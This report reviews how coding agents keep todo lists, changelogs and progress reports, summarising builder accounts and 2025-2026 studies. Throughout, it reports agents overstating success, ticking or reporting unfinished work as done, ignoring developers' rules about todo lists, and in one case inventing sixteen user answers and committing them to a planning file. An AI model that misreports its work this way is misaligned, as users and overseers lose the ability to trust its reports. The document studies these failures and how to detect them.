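Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent on one request, a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked plausible at first. It had editors for levels and characters, and the characters appeared on the screen in play mode, but they didn't respond to the keyboard. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and this wasn't visible in the interface. The full harness's version was unpolished, but a person could play the game.

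This is only weak evidence that the evaluator in particular helped, because the full harness also had a planner and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. In Anthropic's logs, though, the evaluator found specific faults. Prabaker and Wilson mention one, an ordering of the server's routes that had passed the unit tests but could have failed in real use.

The evaluator was unreliable at first too. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Someone at Anthropic spent several rounds reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from their own, and rewriting its instructions. Even then, it missed some bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

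### What Anthropic dropped with newer models

Parts of these harnesses existed to compensate for weaknesses in particular models. Sonnet 4.5, for example, started wrapping up its work early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit, a behaviour that engineers call context anxiety. Anthropic used context resets to deal with this. In a reset, the harness ends the session and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff. Compaction, which shortens the history but keeps the same agent running, wasn't enough because the agent could still rush to finish.

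When newer models came out, Anthropic tested which parts it still needed. Its first attempt, a drastic simplification, performed worse than the original, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time.

| Part | What happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Dropped with Opus 4.5 | The model had largely stopped rushing to finish, so one session with compaction was enough |
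| Sprints | Dropped with Opus 4.6 | The model could work coherently for over two hours without them |
| Evaluation after every sprint | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 | The generator could do many tasks reliably without it |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator built an app with fewer features |
| Evaluator | Kept for difficult work | The generator still missed details and left some features as empty shells |

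Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the context resets as an example of how assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve.

Without the resets, a written handoff is less important within a single build because the same session continues from start to finish. Accurate records are still needed. Prabaker and Wilson warn that compaction summaries can drift from what happened, and they kept the shared files on disk.

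Moving the evaluation to the end also delays the first outside check. With sprints, the evaluator tested each feature soon after the generator finished it. In a later test, the generator worked on a music production program for more than two hours, most of the build, before handing it over. Until then, no other agent had tested any claims in the generator's notes.

The evaluator then found several features that looked finished but mostly didn't work. Users could see audio clips on the timeline but couldn't drag them. After another round of work, the record button still switched on and off without capturing sound from the microphone. As with the database fix that Yang and colleagues describe, the diff would have looked normal, and someone had to use the button to find the fault.

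Anthropic found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do well. This judgement is about the quality of the finished software, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the generator's reports on its own work also became more accurate.

### Notes and changelogs that Claude wrote unprompted

Manus and Anthropic instructed their agents to keep records, but Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so without instructions. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model frequently wrote files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md, both for the user and for its own later use.

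Cognition tried relying on the model's notes instead of the compaction and summaries in Devin's existing memory system. Devin performed worse and lacked specific knowledge, and Cognition reported that the model couldn't identify what it was missing. The notes weren't comprehensive enough, and the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details.

That remark points to a difficulty with any notes written for a later session. While the model is working, everything it needs is in its context, so it has to predict which details a reader without that context will lack. It may record that it fixed the login bug but omit that the fix works only with one version of a library, because the version is already in its context. Nothing in the notes would then prompt the model to look for the missing detail in the next session.

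Writing more didn't reliably solve the problem. Cognition sometimes saw the agent spend more tokens on summaries than on the task itself, and the model wrote more summaries when it had less context left. Cognition also observed context anxiety in the same model, which took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near its context limit, though it often had plenty of context left. The model may therefore write the most summaries when its work is most likely to be unfinished. Cognition doesn't report whether the summaries described incomplete work as complete.

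Some of this depended on the harness. Cognition reduced the early finishes by repeating its instructions at the start and end of the prompt. It also found that the model behaved normally when given a million-token context window with actual use capped at 200,000 tokens. Cognition thought better prompts would probably improve the notes as well.

Cognition's report is the most direct one from a builder about changelogs that an agent keeps, but it mentions CHANGELOG.md only as one example of the model's notes. Cognition doesn't compare any changelog with the changes in a project, so its findings are more about how useful the notes are to the next session than whether their entries are true.

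Prabaker and Wilson describe a format that would give a changelog more detail that can be checked. They recommend a timestamped work log that records what the agent tried, which bug the evaluator found, what fix the agent applied, whether it worked and the state of the project afterwards. They also recommend that the agent keep an up-to-date description of the project and its files. In the rate-limit example, a log entry might read, "10:20: test of 101st request failed, server accepted it. Added the missing call in the routes file. Test now passes."

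Unlike a todo list, such a log has a place for failed attempts. Ji writes that Manus leaves failed actions and error messages in the context because the model is then less likely to repeat a mistake. An agent that starts a new session with only a ticked-off list can see which approach the last session ended up with, but not the ones it tried first.

### The limits of builders' reports

None of these accounts gives an error rate for the agents' records. Anthropic writes that Claude tended to mark features as complete without proper tests, but doesn't say how many of the 200 features it marked wrongly. Cognition gives figures for improvements, including an 18% rise in planning performance and a 12% rise in overall test scores, but doesn't say how much Devin's performance fell when it relied on the model's notes.

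Builders mostly measure whether the product works. Ji says that Manus's most important test is the one-to-five-star rating users give after a session, and that it also uses automated tests and human reviewers. A user who receives a good report will probably give five stars even if an item in todo.md was wrongly ticked. These methods are also better at revealing false completions than omissions. Someone who tries a game notices that the arrow keys do nothing, but a leftover server or an unlisted database table doesn't show up in a demonstration.

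The builders also choose which failures to describe. The posts by Anthropic and Cognition present products the companies sell, and most of the failures they describe are followed by a solution. This could make failures seem rarer or more common than they are, because a company may leave out failures it hasn't solved or dwell on a rare one to make its solution look more valuable.

Builders give some details from memory, and their accounts don't always agree. In the talk, Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that the behaviour disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's written account places the change earlier, between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Cognition's report also links the behaviour to Sonnet 4.5. A team using Opus 4.5 would therefore get different advice about context resets from the talk than from Anthropic's written account.

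The models covered here range from those of early 2025 to Opus 4.6, and the tools have changed since. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* lists memory, artifacts and skills as ways for Claude Code to carry context between sessions. Newer models may keep better notes than Sonnet 4.5 did, or worse ones if they treat notes as less necessary.

In Anthropic's 2026 harness, the generator assessed its own work at the end of each sprint, then an evaluator passed or failed it. Anthropic published examples of the faults that the evaluator found, but not the share of sprints that the generator approved and the evaluator failed. That share would give an estimate of how often an agent wrongly assesses its work as done. The estimate would be rough because the evaluator missed some bugs and the two agents may have applied different standards.

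## What experiments show about keeping a plan

Manus and Anthropic changed other parts of their harnesses when they changed how their agents kept lists, so their accounts can't isolate the effect of a list. An experiment can do so by holding the rest of the harness fixed. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with and without a todo list that the agents wrote and updated themselves. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a ready-made plan and varied its contents.

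Both groups measured whether the agents solved their tasks. Fan and colleagues didn't check whether ticked items had been done, and the plans that Liu and colleagues supplied had nothing to tick. Their results therefore show how a plan affects the work and are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of todo lists.

### Switching a todo list on and off

Fan and colleagues built a small harness from scratch so that they could remove one part at a time. Its list tool shares its name, `update_plan`, with Codex's but works like Claude Code's TodoWrite, with the same three fields for each item. The tool keeps the list in memory and changes no files.

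Switching the list on added four things to the harness:

- the `update_plan` tool itself
- instructions to write a list before starting any task of about three or more steps, to keep exactly one item in progress, and to mark each item completed the moment it was done
- a reminder on the first turn to write the list before taking any other action
- a copy of the current list before every later turn, with a reminder to keep it up to date

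Switching the list off removed all four. The harness added a fresh copy of the list to the model's input each time and didn't store it in the conversation, so old copies didn't pile up as they did with Manus's todo.md. The other tools, the 128,000-token context window, the compaction method and the 300-step limit stayed the same. With or without the list, the agents had instructions to run tests when appropriate and to claim that a test had passed only if they had run it.

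The models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which are real issues from GitHub projects, and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the SWE-Bench results. In each pair, the first figure is for the list.

| Model | Tasks solved, with / without list | Cost per task | Median turns | Runs that ended without an edit |
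|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 13.6% | $0.09 / $0.02 | 40 / 5 | 27.8% / 68.6% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 46.6% | $0.34 / $0.25 | 33 / 27 | 24.4% / 15.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 67.8% | $2.33 / $3.31 | 74 / 108 | 2.4% / 1.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% / 69.0% | $3.14 / $4.65 | 53 / 68 | 1.2% / 2.0% |

The difference in success is statistically significant only for the 30B model, which solved 126 tasks with the list and 68 without it. The gap is 10 tasks out of 500 for the 550B model and 2 for Mistral. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

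None of the differences in success on Terminal-Bench is significant. The 30B model solved 13.5% of the tasks with the list and 9.0% without it, and the 120B model solved 28.1% either way. The 550B model solved 44.9% with the list and 46.1% without it, and Mistral solved 37.1% with it and 39.3% without it. Across both benchmarks, the three larger models did slightly worse with the list in five of six comparisons and equally well in the other. This is weak evidence of a small real loss, because the models attempted the same tasks and a few unlucky runs could produce most of the apparent loss.

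The smallest model did better with the list because it stopped ending its runs too early. Without the list, its median SWE-Bench run lasted 5 turns, and 58.4% of its runs ended while it was still looking for the relevant code. The model was less likely to send its final message when a list of unfinished items appeared before each turn, which fits Ji's account of todo.md as a way to keep the goal in view.

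The experiment can't show which of the four additions mattered. Writing the steps down at the start may have been enough, or the benefit may have come from seeing them again every turn. A third condition, in which the agent writes a list once and sees it every turn but can't tick items off, would test whether the statuses help.

A written list didn't help the stronger models solve more tasks, which is partly consistent with Anthropic's decision to turn off the task tools by default for newer versions of Claude. But the list did reduce the cost of a SWE-Bench task by about 30% for the 550B model and 32% for Mistral.

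### Fewer checks or an early stop

To find out where the savings came from, Fan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label each turn by its purpose, such as finding code, fixing it or verifying the fix. Its labels matched human annotators' about 94% of the time. Most of the turns that disappeared when the list was on were checks the agent would otherwise have made after editing the code. Fan and colleagues conclude that the list improved the agents' decisions about when to stop by removing redundant checks.

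Success hardly changed, and nearly all runs by the two strongest models still reached an edit. An agent without a list may well rerun tests because it has lost track of which ones it has run.

But the figures could also have a less welcome explanation. The agent may tick its last item, see a fully ticked list before its next turn, and conclude that it has finished. In the rate-limit example, five ticked items could prompt the agent to write its final message, when without them it might have looked at the test output again and noticed the skipped test. The list would then save money because an item wrongly marked complete had ended the work early.

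With the list, the 550B model's average cost fell sharply and it solved 10 fewer tasks. Both results would follow if the list removed useless checks from 490 of the model's runs and cut off a useful check in the other 10.

The study's data on failed runs are inconclusive. GPT-5.5 assigned each unsolved task to the earliest stage that went wrong, and the counts here are converted from the study's percentages. With the list, the 550B model had about 111 runs that failed at writing the patch (the change to the code), compared with 92 without it. For Mistral, the counts were about 94 and 86. Early stopping would produce an increase like this, because another check might have exposed the bad patch. But with the list, the 550B model also had fewer runs that failed at finding the right lines, about 20 compared with 27, so some of the extra patch failures may be runs that got further.

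Failures at the verification stage barely changed, but this is weak evidence about early stopping because each failure is counted only at the earliest stage that went wrong. If an agent writes a bad patch and never tests it, only the bad patch is counted.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to save the list and the code at every turn, then run the benchmark's own tests on each saved version of the code. If the late checks in runs without a list almost never led the agent to fix a failing patch, those checks were redundant. If they sometimes did, researchers could then count how many of the runs with a list that ended soon after the last tick had a failing patch. A better test would show the completed list at the last tick in half of the runs and hide it in the other half. Any difference in when the agents stopped, and in whether their patches worked, would then come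 from seeing the ticked list.

Saved lists would also allow a simple test of accuracy. With the todo list enabled, the 30B model ended 139 of its 500 SWE-Bench runs without editing the project's code. If the final list in any of those runs had an item such as "fix the parser" ticked, the tick was false. Fan and colleagues don't report what the lists in these runs contained, or how often agents followed the instruction to tick items promptly.

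#### Agents that stopped and reported success

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software from research papers running. It has some of the data that Fan and colleagues lack, but for written reports rather than todo lists. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop, and the rest because it ran out of time or steps. In 60 of those 102 runs, the agent reported success although its work failed verification. In another 32, it reported partial success.

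For three of the five models, the agent had run a meaningful check, such as a script from the paper, in every failed run that it ended itself. But it had tested the wrong target, used a weaker check than the benchmark's, or missed a requirement of the task. An agent could tick "verify the installation" in good faith after a check like that. Recording the same facts for runs with and without a todo list would show whether the list makes agents more likely to end failed runs this way.

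#### A smaller test with constraint puzzles

A todo list doesn't always reduce an agent's token use. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tested one with an agent that writes programs to solve constraint problems, such as fitting games into a schedule. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 and attempted 20 easy and 20 hard problems, each three times with the list and three times without it. On the easy problems, it succeeded in 59 of 60 runs without the list and all 60 with it, but the list nearly tripled average token use. On the hard problems, it succeeded in 52 of 60 runs without the list and 45 with it.

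Early stopping could explain the agent's failures on one problem but probably not on another. The agent solved a basketball schedule in all three runs without the list and in none with it, and its average token use fell from 752,000 to 181,000, which is consistent with stopping early. The agent also went from three successes to none on the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but its token use rose from 62,000 to 286,000, so stopping too soon is an unlikely cause. Szeider suggests that keeping the list sometimes distracted the agent from the problem.

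The list also helped with three hard problems, including one that the agent solved twice with the list and never without it. With three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably luck. In a separate comparison of models, Haiku 4.5 solved the basketball problem in one run out of three. Szeider didn't score the lists' accuracy either, so it is unknown whether the agent had ticked every item when it gave up on the schedule.

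### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Liu and colleagues asked whether agents carry out a plan. They used SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software issues, which gives agents a four-phase plan in its standard instructions but no list to update. The agent finds and reads the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), patches the code, and tests the patch (validation).

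The 21,120 runs came from four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most were attempts at 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The eight settings were the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, no plan, and five altered plans. One altered plan left out reproduction, one left out validation, one added extra runs of the project's existing tests, one added a closing summary of changes, and one put patching before reproduction.

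#### How they measured compliance

A program assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase, mostly by what it did and when. For example, a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit to the application and as validation afterwards. The program then calculated three scores:

- Phase compliance = planned phases that occur at least once ÷ all planned phases
- Order compliance = the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ all planned phases
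- Phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ all phases that are in the plan, in the run or in both

The overall compliance score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Suppose an agent reads some code, patches it and submits the result. It has carried out two of the four phases, in the right order, and added nothing. Its scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its overall compliance score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

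Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly. But a single action is enough for a phase to count, so an agent that writes a test after its patch gets credit for validation even if the test fails or checks the wrong function. A high score therefore shows that the agent attempted each kind of step, but not that it finished the steps, which is what a tick on a todo list is meant to record.

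#### What agents skipped

Agents skipped the reproduction phase more often than any other, and every model except Devstral-small tended to skip it. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading the code to patching it on easier tasks, but followed the plan more closely on harder ones. The DeepSeek models sometimes wrote a reproduction test before they had looked at the code. Someone who read the standard plan as a record of these runs would be wrong about whether the agent had reproduced the bug more often than about any other phase.

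Skipping a phase of the plan wasn't always a mistake. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that solved the task, but the other two models showed no clear relationship between compliance and success. All four models solved fewer tasks when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, yet each also solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan. Some of these successes were luck, since results varied between repeated runs. In the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent with the plan had written a reproduction test as instructed, but the test was wrong and the agent kept changing its patch to try to pass it.

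#### Poor plans and reminders

An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small performed only slightly worse without a plan, because they mostly carried out the usual phases anyway. Their performance dropped noticeably more when the plan listed every phase except reproduction. They also reproduced bugs less consistently with that plan than with none, so the omission seems to have led them to skip reproduction more often.

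DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse with the incomplete plans, but for a different reason. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 tasks, and the repeated errors eventually ended the run. Adding the closing summary caused the same problem in 413 tasks. These results reflect how easily a change of instructions could disrupt the model more than they reflect the quality of the plans.

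GPT-5 mini did far worse with the plan that left out validation, because it relied on validation to find bad patches and improve them before submitting. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. Checks after an edit are clearly not redundant for some models, so the saving that Fan and colleagues found with two strong models may come with a larger drop in performance for others.

Reminders worked better than changes to the plan. When the harness repeated the standard plan every five steps, the interval that Anthropic once used for its todo reminders, all four models solved more tasks. Compliance with the plan clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories. The reminders restated the plan without requiring agents to report what they had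 done, so the result doesn't show that reminding an agent to update its todo list makes the list more accurate.

Agents' compliance with plans was lower on harder tasks. It fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are also less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. This comparison used only 31 tasks. Agents often kept returning to navigation and patching without reaching validation. If the same is true of todo lists, they are less likely to match the work on harder tasks, where readers most need an accurate record.

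### Scoring an agent's own plan

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked whether the items a coding agent ticked on its own todo list match its actions. Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, have scored agents' final reports this way, and two studies have scored plans that agents wrote themselves.

The closest experiment is in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026). In one condition, a model wrote a plan before starting and then worked with the plan in its context. A program with fixed rules looked for actions matching each step. A run passed if the program found every step it could score, in the planned order, even if the agent did other things in between.

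By this strict test, an agent's opening plan is a poor guide to what it does later. On SWE-bench Verified, 25.4% of runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed, compared with 23.5% by Qwen3.6-35B and 12.1% by Gemma-4-26B. Plans averaged about five steps, and runs with long plans passed less often. For Qwen, the pass rate fell from 48% for the shortest plans to 14% for plans of six or seven steps.

The standard is strict, because an agent fails if it completes only four of five steps or completes all five in a different order. The agents also wrote their plans once and never updated them. An agent that finds the bug in an unexpected file should depart from its plan, and with a todo list it could revise the items to match. These figures therefore describe the gap between the agents' initial plans and their work, which ticking off and rewriting todo items is supposed to close.

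In the study by Oota and colleagues, two people independently judged 100 runs from a benchmark of simulated household tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the program was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35. Agreement on a similar scale was 0.99 in the study by Liu and colleagues. Deciding whether a series of actions carries out a loosely worded step is much harder than deciding whether an action is an edit or a test. Todo items such as "clean up the config" would probably raise the same problem, so a study of their accuracy would need clear rules for what counts as done.

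*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of fixed rules to judge agents, and one of these judges assessed whether an agent's actions followed its stated plan. In 59 runs by agents that research questions on the web, human annotators linked 65 of 281 errors to a failure to follow the plan. The judge caught 89% of those 65. Only about half of the problems it flagged matched an error the annotators had recorded, although some of the others were real errors they had missed.

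Another judge used by Jia and colleagues checked whether an agent had completed all the to-do tasks it had set itself, which is very close to checking whether a todo list is correct. But the same judge also covered faulty reasoning, disobeyed instructions and poor recovery from errors, and they give no separate figure for to-do tasks. They couldn't score plan-following in their 31 coding-agent runs because the agent didn't write down a plan.

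## What studies of real sessions found

Researchers have used thousands of session logs to estimate how often coding agents misstate their work. The logs are useful because developers often object in the chat when work an agent reported as finished turns out to be broken. The estimates mostly cover agents' messages and final reports. Todo lists appear in a handful of cases, and none of the studies gives the share of ticks that were false.

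### The session logs

Much of the evidence comes from one collection, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, including the users' prompts, the agents' replies and about 2 million tool calls. Around 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

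These developers chose to publish their logs, so they are probably not typical users. Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who abandons the agent's output may never commit a log of it, so the worst sessions may also be missing.

The users in SWE-chat watch their agents fairly closely. They interrupted Claude Code or objected to its output on about half of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These users are probably more likely to object to a false claim than users who only read the summary.

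### Misreports that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and developers had exported the other 14,789 with a tool called SpecStory, mostly from code editors such as Cursor. The study counted episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, but only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the chat.

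GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted evidence didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then labelled every episode with one or more kinds of failure. Inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstates the status of its own work, appeared in 22.58% of episodes (20.36% in editors and 26.66% on the command line).

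The 22.58% figure for misreported work is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong, not a share of sessions. A session can contain several such episodes or none. The figure comes to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect only about 18% of the 20,574 sessions even if each occurred in a different session.

The share of sessions with any misreport could still be higher than 18%, because an episode doesn't count if the developer never noticed the false claim, or noticed it and fixed the code without saying so. The second pass may also have removed some real cases. In about 4,900 of the discarded episodes, the agent was accused of not doing something that it could have done outside the log, and a chat log alone is often weak evidence that such work is missing.

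#### A growing share of a shrinking total

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per user turn, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew. The growing share doesn't prove that agents misreported their work more often. For example, if 1,000 turns first produced 100 episodes, 20 of them misreports, and later produced 60 episodes, 15 of them misreports, the share would rise from 20% to 25% even though the number of misreports fell.

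The fall in episodes per turn and the rise in the share of misreports may reflect a growing proportion of command-line sessions rather than any change in the agents. Command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period, and they had fewer episodes per turn than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132) and a larger share of misreports. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share of misreports still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant.

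#### Complaints about todo lists

Some developers told the agent to reuse an existing todo list, or to mark tasks done only with the developer's explicit approval. The agents ignored these requests, in some cases even after repeated objections. Tang and colleagues treat this as breaking a developer's rule, their largest category at 38.33% of episodes, so the 22.58% figure may exclude these cases. They don't give a separate count.

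Either habit can make a list misleading even when the code works. If the agent starts a second list, the first keeps its old statuses, and a later reader has to guess which list is current. If the developer has defined "done" as "I have approved it", ticking an item before approval makes the list wrong. Kilo Code builds an approval step into its todo tool, but these developers apparently relied only on an instruction to the agent.

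In another episode, a developer asked an agent to re-verify task 211 item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were in place and the feature was complete, and said it had checked the documentation's checklist, the code and an executable test. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. If none of the ten items mentioned that column, all ten could have been in place while the feature was broken.

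### Comparing claims with the record

To examine more closely what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues recovered the full report behind each of 1,221 self-reporting annotations by Tang and colleagues. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake.

An agent's admission may only show that it gave way to an annoyed user, so Yang and colleagues also compared each claim with the original request and the commands, outputs and file contents in the log. Two of them classified the claims independently, with an agreement of 0.757, where 1 is perfect.

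They could classify 339 claims. The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed a merge to a different branch from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", when the output showed only that a code checker had run |
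| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence that no test had traced to it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check of the previous version |

Agents seldom invented work. Of the 339 claims, 13 misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Usually the agent had done real work but overstated the result. In 110 claims, it said that something was complete or correct when a required part wasn't. In another 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver under some condition, and in 56 it treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked.

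If todo lists go wrong in the same way, a quick look at the code won't catch most items wrongly marked as done. But these percentages cover only claims that users challenged and agents conceded. Users are more likely to notice a button that doesn't work than a bad explanation of why it failed, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

#### Six pending todos, then fourteen

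The case closest to todo lists involves a project that kept each pending todo in a separate file. An agent added four todos to the existing six and reported, "Pending todos: 6 → 14", but the directory contained ten. The wrong total was also in STATE.md, which recorded the state of the project.

The user questioned the jump. The agent then listed the directory, counted ten files, and corrected STATE.md. The correction reached the main branch through a pull request.

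The four new files existed and the agent had committed them, so only its summary was wrong. The agent may have reached fourteen by adding the new files twice, but Yang and colleagues don't establish this. A short script that counted the files would have avoided the error.

The user seems to have noticed only because the jump was so large. If the agent had written 11, the number might have stayed in STATE.md for the next session. An overcount does little harm, since a later agent would at worst look for todos that don't exist, but an undercount could lead it to stop while work remained.

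These files listed future work and had no statuses for the agent to tick during a session. The case is therefore direct evidence about a progress file and a count of todos, but not about agents ticking items they hadn't finished.

#### A higher limit that the page didn't use

In another case, the user of a web application wanted to see all the findings rated high or critical. The agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the page's own searches still specified 100 results, which overrode the new default.

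The accuracy of a todo list here would have depended on its wording. The agent could have correctly ticked off "raise the default limit to 20,000", but ticking off "show all high and critical findings" would have been false. The second wording is more natural at the start, when the agent knows what the user wants but not yet which line of code controls it.

### How common unfaithful reports were

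Disputed cases can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the results.

The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

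This rate is per report, so a report with one wrong claim counts the same as a report with ten. A rate per claim would be closer to the correctness of a todo list. Yang and colleagues don't state one, but we can estimate it from their test of an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The detector's precision and recall are consistent with 484 unfaithful claims, or 20.5% of the total, which would put the reports' correctness at just under 80%.

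The unfaithful claims were also concentrated in a minority of reports. Reports had about six claims each, so if a fifth of all claims had been wrong at random, well over half of the reports would have contained at least one wrong claim. At least 336 of the 484 unfaithful claims were in the 57 reports that had three or more, since the reports with one or two contained at most 148 in total. Someone who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

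Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.24% figure applies to their sample and does not estimate the rate for SWE-chat as a whole, partly because they took one report per session, which gave each report in a long session a smaller chance of selection. They also excluded claims from the unfaithful count when the log couldn't show whether they were true, so some reports may contain false claims that weren't counted.

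### What a challenged claim cost

Once a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.29 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because some long cases raised the averages. These times exclude the gaps before a user's next message, so they leave out most of the time users spent reading and thinking.

The average of 12.71 minutes overstates the agent time added by inaccurate reports alone, because it includes work that would have been necessary even after an accurate report. After the merge on the wrong branch, the agent had to find the right repository and push the merge there, whatever it had reported. In the todo case, the wrong number caused almost all of the follow-up work.

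Yang and colleagues had a model label users' messages and then reviewed its labels. In these exchanges, 40.28% of the users' messages were labeled dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the message that first challenged the claim, the figure was still 30.71%. Some users would probably have been annoyed by the broken software even if the agent had reported it accurately.

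### Finding false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the log that came before it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log, and gives a verdict with the evidence. The four categories in the table guide what it looks for. Its input excludes the user's later objections.

The comparison method gave the same model the same reports and logs with only the question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found).

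The published percentages imply that FaithDetector found about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question found 289 and raised 78. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had infinite scroll when the page had a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector flagged the error. It also wrongly flagged a claim about a file that `npm install` normally creates, because nobody had checked that the file was there.

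These results are promising for todo lists, but a ticked item gives a detector less information to check. A detector can compare "Added infinite scroll" with the code, whereas "improve the entity list" is too vague to contradict. The detector also needs the session log, which a colleague who receives only a todo file won't have.

### Overselling across whole sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research lab Transluce, covers everything the agent wrote for the user, including commit messages, documentation and checklists as well as the final report. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and decide whether the agent had oversold its work. The test was whether a reasonable user would believe the work was "materially better, more complete, or more verified" than the evidence supported.

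By this measure, agents oversold their work in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, though most cases were minor. Transluce classed 1.8% of sessions as severe because the overselling was flagrant, such as invented test results, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Transluce used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict before accepting it.

The total is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found, but this is weak confirmation because both figures come from SWE-chat and the methods differ in ways that may cancel out. Transluce counts a misleading claim anywhere in the session, even if the agent later corrects it, which should raise the rate, but it ignores false statements that wouldn't mislead the user about anything important, which should lower it.

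Transluce also judged 3,627 sessions from its own staff's work and found overselling in 5.7% of them, with 0.1% severe. The users, tasks and models may all have differed. Since the rates differed sixfold under the same judge, a team can't assume its own rate is near a third.

The result also mostly describes one model, Opus 4.6, which handled 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling and has since been replaced by newer models. The overselling rate for Opus 4.7 was 17.4%, but that figure comes from only 46 sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models by these rates because people use different models for different tasks.

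#### A file of decisions that nobody made

One of Transluce's severe cases involved a file written for later sessions. A planning workflow required the agent to interview the user and save the answers in CONTEXT.md, which other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. Each time, the agent made up an answer and attributed it to the user. It then wrote these made-up answers into the file and committed it.

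The user was confused about where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted inventing them. This is a worse failure than the miscounted todos, which anyone could check by recounting a directory, because nothing in the project could have exposed it. The only evidence against CONTEXT.md was the user's memory and the empty results in the session log, and a new session would have had neither.

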